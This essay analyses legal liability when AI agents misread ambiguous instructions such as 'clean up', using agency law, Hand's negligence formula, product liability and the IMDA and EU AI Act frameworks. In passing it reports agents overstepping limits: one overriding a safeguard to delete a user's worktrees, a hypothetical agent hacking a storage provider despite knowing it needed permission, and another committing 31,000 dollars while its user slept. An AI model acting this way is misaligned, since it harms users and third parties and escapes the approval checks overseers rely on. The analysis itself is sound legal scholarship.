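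The potential loss is the hardest element to find in agency law. Neither section 2.02 nor Goff's remark mentions how much is at stake. English law takes it into account through the duty of care. In *Quincecare*, where a company chairman misappropriated a loan, Mr Justice Steyn listed factors that may affect whether a bank should make inquiries, including the amount involved, the need for a prompt transfer, any unusual features, and how easily the bank can inquire. The UK Supreme Court quoted the list in explaining what reasonable care requires when someone may be defrauding a customer by giving instructions in the customer's name. The same factors could reasonably guide an agent with an ambiguous instruction, but the list includes no weights for them.

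But the court rejected Steyn's broader method of deriving the bank's duty from a "sensible compromise" between preventing fraud and letting banks do business efficiently. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, said that such compromises were for legislators and other policymakers, and that a court deciding a contract claim should ask what the parties had agreed. A large potential loss can therefore be a reason to check an unclear order more carefully, but it doesn't by itself create a duty to question a clear one. Negligence law offers a more direct way to weigh the loss.

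Under section 2.02, a court would have to consider the potential loss through the context and the agent's fiduciary duty. A reasonable person would want clearer instructions before doing something ruinous than something trivial. English judges have interpreted broad permission in a similar way. Sir Harold Reckitt authorised his solicitor to sign cheques on his account and told his bank that this authority applied "without restriction". The solicitor used a cheque to help buy himself a Rolls-Royce. In 1929 the law lords refused to read the authority as allowing this, and Viscount Sumner objected to giving ambiguous words a meaning with "no relation to the realities of life". That case concerned dishonesty, but a court could use the same reasoning when an agent takes a casual phrase as permission to destroy someone's work.

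### The Harbour folder and the worktrees

"Clean up" doesn't plainly mean "delete", and the assistant gives a 10 per cent probability to the other reading. If the user is at the screen and the deletion would be permanent, the user has a good argument under the English cases that the assistant should have asked. If the user has gone home and nothing is urgent, archiving is easier to defend, because it leaves both outcomes open until the user replies.

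A court that applied only the older rule about reasonable mistakes could excuse the deletion. The user would therefore have a stronger case arguing that the assistant should have asked than arguing that its reading of the instruction was unreasonable. If there were a backup, the user could claim only $10 for the trouble, though the instruction would be just as unclear.

The lender in Smith's case wrote the muddled letters itself, so it was fair to make the lender bear the loss. That reason is much weaker when the user only said yes to an agent's own vague offer, as happened with Gaubert's 29 worktrees.

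Banking practice also gives whoever writes an instruction a reason to make it clear. *Unclear or Ambiguous Instructions in the World of Documentary Credits* discusses international rules from 1993 that required instructions for a letter of credit to be "complete and precise" but didn't specify what would happen if they weren't. In the case the paper examines, a bank issued a letter of credit with one list of required documents and mentioned others in a jumble of special conditions. The bank then rejected documents that met only the list, and English appeal judges held that it was wrong to do so.

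Gaubert had also left the method open. By analogy with the bank cases, the agent should have chosen one with reasonable care, and running the loop without `--force` would have protected his unsaved work. The company's best reply is that the agent displayed its commands and Gaubert approved them. But Smith explained his reading in ordinary English, in letters he and the lender were exchanging about the loan. A command in code gives much weaker notice, especially to a user who has approved so many that he no longer reads them.

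### Whether the rules can govern software

These rules can't apply directly to the software. DeMott explains that agency requires two persons who both consent to the relationship, and an agent who is subject to the principal's control and owes the principal loyalty. A program isn't a legal person, can't consent and has no money to pay damages.

The company that runs the program could in principle be the user's agent, but a court won't assume that it is. DeMott discusses a case in which customers who bid for hotel rooms on Priceline.com argued that the company was acting as their travel agent. They said it had breached its duty by keeping the difference between their bids and the hotels' lower rates without telling them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2013 because the customers hadn't shown an agency relationship. An AI company could likewise argue that it sells a tool and has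 never agreed to act for each user.

Some scholars would adapt agency law anyway. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), uses it to identify problems such as unequal information, discretion and loyalty. He doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will be enough for systems that act very quickly and make decisions people can't interpret, so he also calls for new technical and legal arrangements.

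In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that the ways programs interact already provide means of preventing unwanted actions, perhaps more effectively than rules for human agents do. They would keep people responsible for what the software does and wouldn't give it legal personhood.

Engineering is the better solution when it can make a mistake harmless. If every deleted folder stays recoverable until the user confirms its removal, the assistant needs to ask about far fewer instructions. But an agent can override a safeguard, as Gaubert's did, and someone then has to decide whether the user or the company bears the loss.

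The reasonable-reading test applies to software fairly well because it doesn't depend on whether the program understands anything. A court can ask what a reasonable person with the same messages and files would have understood the instruction to mean. It would have to decide which stored information counts as known to the assistant, including whether an old message counts if the program could have searched for it but didn't.

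The duty of loyalty is harder to apply to AI assistants. A human agent needs the principal's specific and informed consent to do anything that would otherwise be disloyal. A company that sells an assistant may want it to ask few questions because customers pay for speed. A general clause in the company's standard terms would hardly count as specific and informed consent.

Courts should be most cautious about giving companies the protection that Smith received. He was dealing with one lender's confusing letters and had explained what he intended to do. A company chooses how its assistant will handle the instruction "clean up" for all its users, and can check its records to see how often they object. A company that knows one user in ten wants the files kept has a much weaker claim to be excused for a reasonable mistake.

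In Britain, a user may not need to prove agency. The UK Supreme Court points out that every contract to supply services in the course of a business includes an implied promise to use reasonable care and skill. If a court treated the assistant as such a service, the user could argue that the company broke this promise by letting the assistant act on a plainly ambiguous instruction without asking. The company might rely on a contract term that puts the risk on the user, but an unfair term doesn't bind a consumer.

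## Turning the calculation into a negligence test

A promise to use reasonable care doesn't specify how much care is reasonable. Negligence law, under which people pay for harm they cause through carelessness, has a well-known formula for deciding this. The American judge Learned Hand set it out in a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944.

### The barge with nobody on board

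*United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947) concerns the barge *Anna C*, which was carrying flour and lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied up outside her. A tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster adjusted her lines badly, and all six barges drifted away. The *Anna C* struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. Her owner's attendant had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon and hadn't come back.

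Hand held that the care an owner owes depends on the probability that the barge will break loose (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

Hand applied the formula without putting numbers into it. He reasoned that crews were constantly moving barges around the wartime harbour, that the January days were short, and that someone might well be careless in the rush. He concluded that the owner should have had an attendant on board during working hours. But he also wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and he left open whether anyone had to be there at night.

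Judge Hand thought custom might settle whether a barge needs someone aboard at night, but he said it isn't always a defence. He cited an 1843 decision that held an unattended schooner liable for drifting into another ship, although leaving ships unattended was normal in that harbour. Likewise, an AI company can't count on escaping liability because its competitors' agents also delete files without asking.

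The barge's owner was both careless and a victim, so Hand had to decide how much of its own loss it should bear. He considered the collision damage and the sinking damage separately. The owner recovered all of its loss from the collision, which an attendant couldn't have prevented because the men adjusting the lines would have ignored his protests. It had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, since an attendant could have called for help before the barge sank.

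Likewise, a question is a precaution only to the extent that the answer would have prevented the loss. *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2005) makes this explicit by comparing the burden of a precaution with the reduction in expected harm it would bring, rather than with the whole of P × L. The question that Gaubert's agent asked about his worktrees wasn't a precaution, because he would have answered yes on either reading.

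### Whose carelessness

Since software can't be negligent, a claimant has to show that some person or company should have made it ask. This is usually the developer that designed the agent, the deployer that set it up (the user's employer, for example) or the user.

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests starting with what each party controls. It reports the discussions of more than 20 members of the country's legal community. For the Harbour folder, the division might look like this:

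| Party | What it controls | What it might do carelessly |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing and built-in confirmations | Sell an assistant that permanently deletes files when told to "clean up" |
| Deployer | Permissions, backups and settings | Let the assistant delete shared folders and switch off the backup |
| User | The instruction and the answers | Answer "delete" without reading the question |

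"Developer" may cover several companies. One trains the language model, another supplies the tools it uses, and a third builds and sells the assistant. The working group thought reasonable care by the company that trains the model could include telling the others how often the model seeks human confirmation. The company that sells the assistant could be expected to test whether the assistant follows instructions and to give users a way to approve its actions.

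The paper works through a hypothetical case in which Alice always tells her agent to get permission before taking high-impact actions. One night she instructs it to sign her up for a popular class when registration opens at midnight. The agent can't access the document with her details because the company that stores it is carrying out maintenance. It hacks into the company's servers, prolonging the outage and exposing other customers' data. Its written reasoning shows that it classed the hack as an action that needed permission, but went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

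A missed class is a small loss compared with a break-in, so the agent should have given up on the class or waited until morning. Alice had already taken the obvious precaution. The working group saw that constantly watching the agent as well could be a large burden for her, especially as agents take on more tasks. If anyone was careless, it was probably one of the companies that built the agent, though the group accepted that the harm might have happened even though they all took reasonable care.

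For the Harbour folder, assume that one company develops the assistant and runs it.

### The folder under Hand's formula

In the original case there is no backup, and one user in ten who says "clean up" wants the files kept. P is 0.1 and L is 1,000 dollars, so P × L is 100 dollars. A question costs only 2 dollars, so the company is negligent if its assistant deletes the folder without asking.

Asking isn't the only precaution, though. Archiving the folder would also have saved the files. Its burden is the 8 dollars of convenience that each of the ninety users who wanted deletion would lose, an average of 7.20 dollars per user. The options compare as follows, in dollars per user:

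| What the assistant does | Burden | Expected injury that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes without asking | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Deletes, but files stay recoverable for a month | 0 | 20.80 | 20.80 |
| Does nothing | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Archives | 7.20 | 0 | 7.20 |
| Asks, then does as told | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The calculation for recoverable deletion again assumes that 80 per cent of users notice in time and that the rest lose everything. It also treats storage as free.

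Now suppose the user has gone home, so asking costs 8 dollars, while archiving would have prevented the same injury for 7.20 dollars. The company is at fault because its assistant deleted a folder it could have archived. Under the bare formula, the company also seems to be at fault for not asking, since 8 dollars is still far less than 100, but a court that found fault on that ground would be requiring the more expensive precaution.

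Archiving can be the cheaper precaution even when each question costs 2 dollars. If 5 per cent of users answer wrongly, the total cost of asking rises to 7.36 dollars, slightly more than the cost of archiving.

A precaution already in place reduces what more the company has to do. Feldman and Kim give an example in which the victim of a possible accident has already spent 40 dollars to halve the expected harm from 100 dollars to 50. The other party could remove the remaining risk for 60 dollars but isn't negligent for declining, because that would mean spending 60 dollars to save 50. In the same way, a company that keeps deleted files for a month has to weigh the cost of asking only against the injury that remains. If that injury is 20.80 dollars, the company still has to ask a question that costs 2 dollars. If 99 per cent of users notice a wrong deletion in time, the remaining injury falls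 to 1.99 dollars and the company no longer has to ask.

### A reasonable alternative design

Courts make a similar comparison in some American product liability cases. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that a product can be defective because of its design, its manufacture or its warnings. Product liability is usually strict, so a court doesn't consider how careful the manufacturer was. But the test for a design defect can resemble negligence, because the court considers whether a better design existed.

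Lawyers call that better design a reasonable alternative design. The claimant identifies a change that would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and the court weighs that reduction against the burden of the change, including any loss of usefulness. This is Hand's comparison applied to a product. For the Harbour assistant, the alternatives are the other rows of the table. A claimant would point to the design that asks before permanently deleting anything or the one that archives by default.

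Judging the design also means asking whether the alternative works for everyone who uses the product, which is easy to overlook when judging a single accident. A question that would obviously have helped the user who lost the folder would also interrupt the nine who wanted it deleted, and the 2 dollars per user in the table includes them.

It is uncertain whether an assistant is a product. Gabison and Xian note that software resembles both products and services, and that agents become more like services as they gain autonomy. Services normally fall under negligence. IMDA notes that Singapore's product liability rules don't cover losses arising from AI, while a European Union directive will impose liability for defects in AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

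### Worth asking and required to ask

Suppose the assistant archives the Harbour folder without asking, although a question would have cost only 2 dollars. Asking would have been better by 5.20 dollars on average, but the company owes no damages for the assistant's failure to ask, because archiving injured no one. Everyone's files survived, though the users who wanted deletion got a worse result than they would have if the assistant had asked.

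An assistant's designer and a court are therefore applying different tests. A question is worth asking if the answer is expected to improve the result, for whatever reason, by more than the question costs. The legal test considers only injury. Write H for the expected injury to everyone whose losses count and B for the burden of a precaution. The law of negligence requires an assistant to ask before taking an action if:

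- H(acting without asking) − H(asking first) > B(asking), and
- B(asking) + H(asking first) is lower than the same total for any other precaution.

The requirement to ask applies to a particular action. An assistant must ask before deleting the folder, but it may instead archive the folder without asking.

| What the assistant would do unasked | Cost of a question | Worth asking? | Required to ask? |
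|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, no backup | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Delete, no backup | 8 | No, archiving is better | No, it should archive |
| Delete, with a backup | 2 | Yes, by 1 dollar | No, the expected injury is only 1 dollar |
| Archive | 2 | Yes, by 5.20 dollars | No, nobody is injured |

This distinction is an inference from Hand's formula. Hand didn't draw it himself, and it isn't settled law. It depends on treating a missed benefit differently from a loss, which has some support in legal practice. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) cites research finding that people are more likely to be entitled to compensation for an actual loss than for a lost chance of a gain.

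They doubt that the moral difference is so large. They think a client has grounds for complaint if a financial planner is more cautious than the client wants, which makes losing the original investment less likely but also makes a high return less likely. The ninety Harbour users who wanted deletion have a similar complaint, worth 8 dollars each. These users could complain to the company as customers, or under the contract if the company promised in it that the assistant would delete what they asked it to. It is harder to see why they should have a claim for carelessness.

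A legal duty to ask whenever asking is worthwhile would also cover every choice of font and filename, and a company would have to defend thousands of harmless guesses.

### Losses to other people

Hand's formula counts injuries to strangers. Hand described a drifting vessel as "a menace to those about her", and many of the cases he reviewed concerned damage to other people's ships. An assistant calculating on its user's behalf leaves out such losses unless the user cares about them.

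Suppose that when a wrong deletion costs 1,000 dollars, the user bears 50 of it and a colleague bears 950. A question costs 8 dollars. The value of each option is then:

| What the assistant does | Counting only the user | Counting everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 13 | −82 |
| Archive | 12.80 | 12.80 |
| Ask | 12 | 12 |

An assistant that serves only its user deletes the folder without asking, which is right by its own standard, while one that considers everyone's interests archives the folder instead. If archiving weren't possible, the second assistant would have to ask, even though the question wouldn't be worth the user's time. The law can therefore require a question that isn't worth asking from the user's point of view.

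The colleague may lose something even when the assistant understands the user correctly. If one in twenty old project folders contains something like the colleague's 600-dollar data set, deleting a folder costs other people an expected 30 dollars. That alone would justify asking a question that costs 2 dollars, provided the question is about who else uses the folder.

Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose passenger hates being late. The car calculates that driving 30 miles an hour over the limit gives it the best chance of arriving on time. The passenger's preference was cautious, but the car satisfies it by endangering everyone else on the road. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers should limit the risks an agent can take for its user when other people would bear the harm.

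The colleague may be unable to sue even if the calculation includes their loss, because a claimant in negligence must also show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. IMDA's working group doubted whether the company that built Alice's agent had a close enough relationship with the storage provider or its customers to owe them a duty, since such a duty might extend to the whole world. The colleague is in a somewhat better position, because a company that sells an assistant for use on shared drives can easily predict that its users will have colleagues.

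### The user's share of the fault

The company will reply that the user should have written "delete" or "archive" instead of "clean up". In hindsight that looks like the easiest precaution, because it would have taken one word. But the user didn't know beforehand which phrase the assistant would misread, so to be safe they would have had to check every instruction for every way it might go wrong. Gabison and Xian call it "impossibly costly" to anticipate every possible scenario in an instruction.

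A fair comparison covers all the user's requests. Suppose a user makes 1,000 requests, of which 100 are unclear. Wording a request precisely takes a little over a minute, worth 1 dollar, so doing it every time costs 1,000 dollars. Answering a question about each unclear request, at 2 dollars a question, costs 200 dollars. If the assistant also asks 90 needless questions, the total is 380 dollars. It is therefore cheaper for users to write naturally and for the assistant to ask when it has to.

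Feldman and Kim show how much depends on what a court assumes about the other party. Now suppose, in their example, that the victim doesn't spend the 40 dollars and the injurer doesn't spend the 60 that would have prevented the accident altogether.

If the court takes the injurer's carelessness as given, the victim was negligent too, because the victim could have spent 40 dollars to reduce the expected harm by 50. But the cheapest arrangement overall is for the injurer alone to spend 60. If the court judges the victim as though the injurer had spent the 60, the victim had no risk left to reduce and wasn't negligent. Feldman and Kim believe that Hand took the other party's actual behaviour as given, and they show that this approach can give both sides poor incentives.

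For AI assistants, the better assumption is that the company takes reasonable care. A user who says "clean up" can reasonably expect the assistant to ask before doing anything permanent. Otherwise a company could reduce what it owes by selling an assistant that never asks and then blaming users for relying on it.

Users can still be at fault. If the assistant explains that it is about to delete 340 files with no backup, and the user says "yes" without reading, a court might reduce the user's damages, as Hand reduced the barge owner's. IMDA's working group proposed judging the user of a general-purpose assistant by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". That person would understand a warning that 340 files will be deleted, but probably not the code that deletes them. A company would have a weak argument that the user should have read the warning if it had already shown them fifty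 needless prompts that day.

A user may also choose an assistant that asks less. Clatterbuck and colleagues think users take on some responsibility when they make an informed choice about how much risk an agent should take. They suggest that developers publish track records, such as the percentage of flights travellers missed with each version of a booking agent. For an assistant that manages files, the useful figure would be how often users tried to recover something it had deleted. A user who switched to a faster mode after seeing that figure would share the blame for a loss, whereas accepting the default would not count as an informed choice.

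### Whose probability

So far P has been 0.1, the true share of users who want their files kept. If a court instead used an overconfident assistant's estimate, the burden of asking would seem to outweigh the expected harm, and the court would excuse the company because its assistant was overconfident.

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish recklessness from negligence. Someone who knows of a risk and doesn't take adequate precautions is reckless, while someone who doesn't know of it but should is negligent, like a driver who has never had the brakes checked. A company resembles the reckless person if its records show that one user in ten objects to deletions and it lets its assistant keep deleting. If the company never looked at its records, it is negligent.

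P should therefore be the estimate that a reasonably well-built assistant, rather than the best one anyone could have built, would have made from the same messages and files. It shouldn't be set in hindsight, because in every lawsuit the loss has already happened, and any precaution would seem worthwhile.

The judges in *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case that IMDA discusses, disagreed about a related problem. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange had led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. To reverse the trades, the exchange had to show that the other side knew about the mistake. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, found no such knowledge and let the trades stand. The dissenting judge asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen an obvious error.

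IMDA considers it an open question whether courts will apply the majority's approach in *Quoine* to AI agents. That approach suits an assistant poorly, since the programmer never considered the Harbour folder. But *Quoine* was about knowledge in contract law. Negligence already depends on what a reasonable person should have known, which is closer to the dissent.

The assistant's own estimate should count only when it puts the risk higher than a reasonable assistant would. If it estimated a 40 per cent chance that the user wanted the files kept, and deleted them anyway, the company can't defend itself by showing that a reasonable assistant would have made a lower estimate. One drawback is that a developer that fears such evidence may prefer an assistant that doesn't record its uncertainty.

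### Paying to find out

The choice of P also affects whether companies investigate what their users want. Shavell (1992) studied this incentive in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. It therefore has the right incentive to learn about a risk, because it keeps any money that better information saves.

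Suppose 10,000 users a year tell a company's assistant to clean up a folder, and it deletes files without asking. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant is misreading a tenth of these requests, and otherwise expects no harm. A study to find out would cost $50,000. If the assistant is misreading requests, the deletions will cost users $1,000,000, while asking everyone would cost $20,000, so finding out would save $980,000. A 10% chance of saving that much makes the study worth $98,000, so the company should pay for it.

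The company will do the study if it has to pay for the deletions regardless of fault. It will also have good reason to do it if a court can find it negligent for what it should have known. But if the court considers only what the company or its assistant believed, the study is a bad investment. It could reveal a serious risk that the company could otherwise say it didn't know about, and the company may then have to choose between having the assistant ask more questions and paying damages.

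Running the study and asking the user are both ways to gather information. Each takes effort now and may show that deletion is a mistake. The company learns from the study how often "clean up" means "keep", while the assistant learns from its question what one user meant.

Contract law has another way to bring out information. A default rule fills a gap that the parties left in their contract. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, describes a special kind that fills the gap in a way at least one party won't like. That party then has an incentive to arrange something else and, in doing so, to reveal what it knows. Boardman credits the idea to Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner's 1989 article on incomplete contracts, and adds that scholars have argued about which real rules, if any, work this way.

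Applied to the Harbour folder, such a rule could make the company bear any loss from an unclear instruction unless its assistant had asked or had stated its reading and allowed time to object. The opposite rule would leave the loss with the user, to encourage precise instructions. The choice depends on what each side knows. The user knows what they want but often doesn't realize the instruction is unclear, while the assistant can see two readings but doesn't know which is right. Making the company bear the loss gives it a reason to have the assistant point out the ambiguity, which the user can then resolve with one word. Penalizing users can't get them to clarify an instruction they don't realize is unclear.

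The rule fails if the company can escape it with a general disclaimer. A warning in the terms of use that the assistant "may take unexpected actions" gives the user no information about the Harbour folder. IMDA's working group worried that if every company in the chain relied on such disclaimers, the user would bear the loss. The company should be able to avoid the penalty only by asking or notifying the user about the particular instruction.

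### Harm that nobody predicted

The developer's main defence is likely to be that the harm was unforeseeable. Negligence law doesn't make people pay for freak accidents, and a developer can argue that nobody could have predicted what its agent would do. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and developers to stress the strange chain of events that led to the injury.

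IMDA notes that the law usually requires a defendant to have been able to foresee the type of harm, but not exactly how it happened. A misread instruction that destroys files is an easy case, since developers have known about this risk for years. Alice's case is harder because, although some financial loss from a personal assistant is foreseeable, the working group thought a court might see hacking a storage provider as an abnormal escalation. Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so unpredictable behavior is foreseeable. The paper responds that this argument is weak unless someone can name the type of harm.

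Abungu goes further in favour of the injured. He argues that developers make agents unpredictable by choosing accuracy and efficiency over designs people can interpret, and shouldn't benefit from that choice in court. He proposes that American courts deciding whether a developer owes a duty of care should accept that autonomous agents can foreseeably cause physical injury. They would still examine the facts closely to decide whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote. His proposal covers only personal injury, which he says the law has long guarded against more strongly than harm to commercial interests, so it wouldn't help the owner of a lost folder.

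Describing the risk broadly also weakens the claimant's case. If the risk is "some harm from something the agent does", P is high, but the matching precaution is asking before every action. At 2 dollars per question, that would cost 2 million dollars for a million actions. If only 8,000 of those actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, asking before just those would cost 16,000 dollars. A claimant who defines the risk as permanent deletion on an unclear instruction has a lower P but a far stronger case.

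### Losses without a price

Justia, the legal website that publishes Hand's opinion, calls his formula "somewhat misleading" because people can evaluate each of the three variables in many ways. This matters most when the lost files are family photographs or the only draft of a novel, because no market price reflects what they were worth to their owner.

A court often doesn't need an exact value for the loss. If a question costs 2 dollars and there is a 10 per cent chance that the user wants the files kept, asking is justified whenever losing the files would be worse than losing 20 dollars. If the files contain a novel, a judge can say they are worth more than that without saying how much more. The formula is less useful when the burden of asking is also hard to price, as when a question would make the user reveal an illness.

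Adding up losses across users can also leave someone with a large loss and no compensation. If only one user in a thousand wants the files kept, the expected injury is 1 dollar and the question costs 2, so the company isn't negligent when the assistant doesn't ask. That spares 999 users a brief interruption, but the remaining user loses 1,000 dollars. Strict liability would compensate that user without requiring the assistant to ask everyone. Some members of IMDA's working group objected that it would treat companies that invest in safeguards the same as those that don't, and might make users careless. As a compromise, the group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, or capping what a company would have to pay.

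## Fixed confirmation rules and proof of what the agent should have asked

Under a negligence test, a company does not learn whether its assistant should have asked before deleting a folder until a court rules on the deletion. A legislature could instead publish a list of actions, such as permanent deletion, that always need the user's confirmation. Lawyers call a general test, such as reasonable care, a "standard" and a specific requirement fixed in advance a "rule."

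*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to decide in advance what they should require. Standards cost more to use, because people have to predict how a court would apply them, and the court then has to apply them to what those people did. People are also more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

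Software strengthens the case for rules. A developer can program "confirm before permanently deleting" once, and the assistant will apply it to millions of requests. The standard "ask when a reasonable assistant would" requires a judgment on every request, and if a user sues over the loss of a 1,000-dollar folder, the expert evidence could easily cost more than the folder. But any list of actions that require confirmation will include some harmless ones and omit some dangerous ones. A rule about deletion makes the assistant ask unnecessarily before deleting a temporary file, but not before overwriting a file, which can also destroy it.

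### A thousand deletion requests

Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 requests that it could carry out by permanently deleting a folder. In 950 of them the user clearly asks for deletion, and the assistant misreads one such request in 10,000. The other 50 are like the Harbour folder, where one user in ten wants the files kept. There are no backups, so a wrong deletion leaves the user $1,020 worse off than the right action. A question costs $2, and we assume for now that every user reads it and answers correctly.

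A fixed rule requires 1,000 questions, which cost 2,000 dollars and prevent every wrong deletion. An assistant that asks only about the 50 unclear requests spends 100 dollars on questions. Its rare mistakes on the 950 clear requests add an expected 97 dollars (950 × 0.0001 × 1,020), for a total of 197 dollars.

That assistant has to recognize the 50, though. Each one it mistakes for a clear request saves a 2-dollar question but adds an expected loss of 102 dollars, so the total rises by 100 dollars. With 18 misses the total is 1,997 dollars, just below the cost of the fixed rule. With 19 or more, the fixed rule is cheaper.

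Some agents can probably meet that requirement. The agent in *CLEAT* that was trained to ask did so for 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. At that rate, it would miss about seven of the 50, for a total of roughly 900 dollars, or about 1,200 dollars if it also asked a question on 18 per cent of the clear requests. But the agents in *AM-Bench* asked in at most 32 per cent of runs, whichever detail was missing. They would miss at least 34 of the 50, and their users would be better off with the fixed rule. Neither test involved deleting folders, so a company should measure how often its own assistant asks, on both vague and clear requests, before claiming that it can be trusted to choose.

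Now suppose some users approve a wrong deletion without reading the question. The expected cost in dollars becomes:

| Share of wrong deletions that users approve | Confirm all 1,000 | Ask about the 50 | Never ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 197 | 5,197 |
| 20% | 3,039 | 1,217 | 5,197 |
| 86% | 6,469 | 4,583 | 5,197 |

The last row uses the share of Anthropic's testers who let a dangerous command through. At that rate, confirming everything is worse than never asking, because the questions cost $2,000 and prevent only about $730 of harm. Asking only about the 50 is still worthwhile, because those questions cost $100 and prevent about $710 of harm.

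The table favours the fixed rule because it assumes that people read the thousandth prompt as carefully as the fiftieth. If users approve 20 per cent of wrong deletions when they see constant prompts, but 5 per cent when they see only occasional ones, the assistant can miss 27 of the 50 unclear requests before the fixed rule does better.

A narrower rule would do better than either. Kaplow points out that a law can be simple or detailed whether lawmakers settle its content before or after people act. A rule could therefore require confirmation only when there is no backup, which the program can check without judging what anyone meant. If 900 of the 1,000 folders had backups, regardless of what their users wanted, the assistant would ask 100 questions at a cost of 200 dollars. If users read the questions, wrong deletions of backed-up folders would add about 138 dollars, for a total of about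 338.

### Confirmation rules in law and practice

American law has had something like a confirmation rule since 1999. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets a person undo certain mistaken transactions if the program they dealt with gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, report that 49 states have enacted the act, and advise companies that sell shopping assistants to let customers review a purchase before it becomes final. They add that a contract can't take away the right to undo such a transaction. The District of Columbia's version, which Justia publishes, also bars the parties from changing that right by agreement.

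The section may protect users less than this advice suggests. The Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error* covers an error "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". Someone who types 100 instead of 1 into a shop's chatbot fits that description, provided they promptly tell the shop. Geoffrey Fowler's egg purchase fits it poorly, because Operator made the mistake and the shop could argue that Operator was acting for Fowler. Deleting one's own folder isn't a transaction with anybody. Stern and Greenwood themselves describe the practical and legal effects as largely untested.

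Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, stop them, and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The article also sets a confirmation rule for remote biometric identification systems. With some exceptions, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

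Companies don't have to comply with the high-risk duties yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other European safety laws already regulate. An ordinary office assistant that tidies folders isn't a high-risk system, so Article 14 won't require it to ask even then.

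Singapore's guidance comes closer to a list of actions that need approval. The government launched the first version on 22 January 2026, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* reports. The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also recommends approval for high-stakes decisions and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it by default. The framework also suggests that an agent summarize its understanding of a request and seek clarification before proceeding.

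These are recommendations, so a company doesn't break the law just by ignoring them, though a court might use them as evidence of what reasonable care involves. One check that IMDA suggests could mislead a company. It treats rare rejections of an agent's actions as a sign that people may be approving without thinking, but in the example of 1,000 deletions, perfectly attentive users would reject only about five. A company would learn more by occasionally showing users a request they ought to refuse, as Anthropic's research vendor did.

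Companies' own confirmation policies mostly concern types of command. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) cites May 2026 documentation saying that Anthropic's Claude Code may require approval to edit files, run commands or use the network. Users can also install hooks, which are small programs that allow an action, deny it or make the agent ask first. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a restricted environment and has approval policies for operations that need wider access. Approval is often optional, however. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites OpenAI documentation that describes configurable approval policies, including fully autonomous execution. Claude Code's auto mode, now the default on several plans, also skips most approvals.

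IMDA describes a more graduated policy that the Chinese company Tencent uses for its coding agent, CodeBuddy. CodeBuddy can read files without asking. Permission to edit them lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can last for a whole project. CodeBuddy requires fresh approval if a familiar command includes something suspicious, and it explains complicated commands and any side effects in plain language. Such an explanation might have saved Gaubert's work.

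### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Yao observes that companies' approval settings control technical risks, and argues that they should also apply to steps with legal consequences. In one motivating case, reported by the New York Times in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about 31,000 dollars. He told the organizers he couldn't pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

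The proposed remedy, which Yao published in June 2026 and calls the Reasonable Agent Standard, judges how a company designed its agent instead of whether one particular decision was right. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of joint action, in which people act together when their plans fit together and each responds to what the other does. Yao doesn't claim that software truly cooperates with anyone, but would require companies to build in features that make up for this:

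- Before any irreversible, legally consequential or financially significant action, or one that affects other people, the agent describes what it plans to do and gets the user's confirmation.
- When it gives advice, the agent shows its sources and how certain it is.
- During long or sensitive tasks, the agent or another program checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- The company keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

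Yao argues that judges and juries can check for these features without expertise in machine learning, which is true in the Harbour case. If the assistant permanently deleted the folder without confirmation, the company failed to meet the standard, and nobody has to decide how likely it was that the user wanted the files kept. The standard also covers the colleague's data set, because deleting it would affect someone else. But it requires the same confirmation for the 950 clear requests as for the 50 unclear ones, so it also incurs the 2,000-dollar cost.

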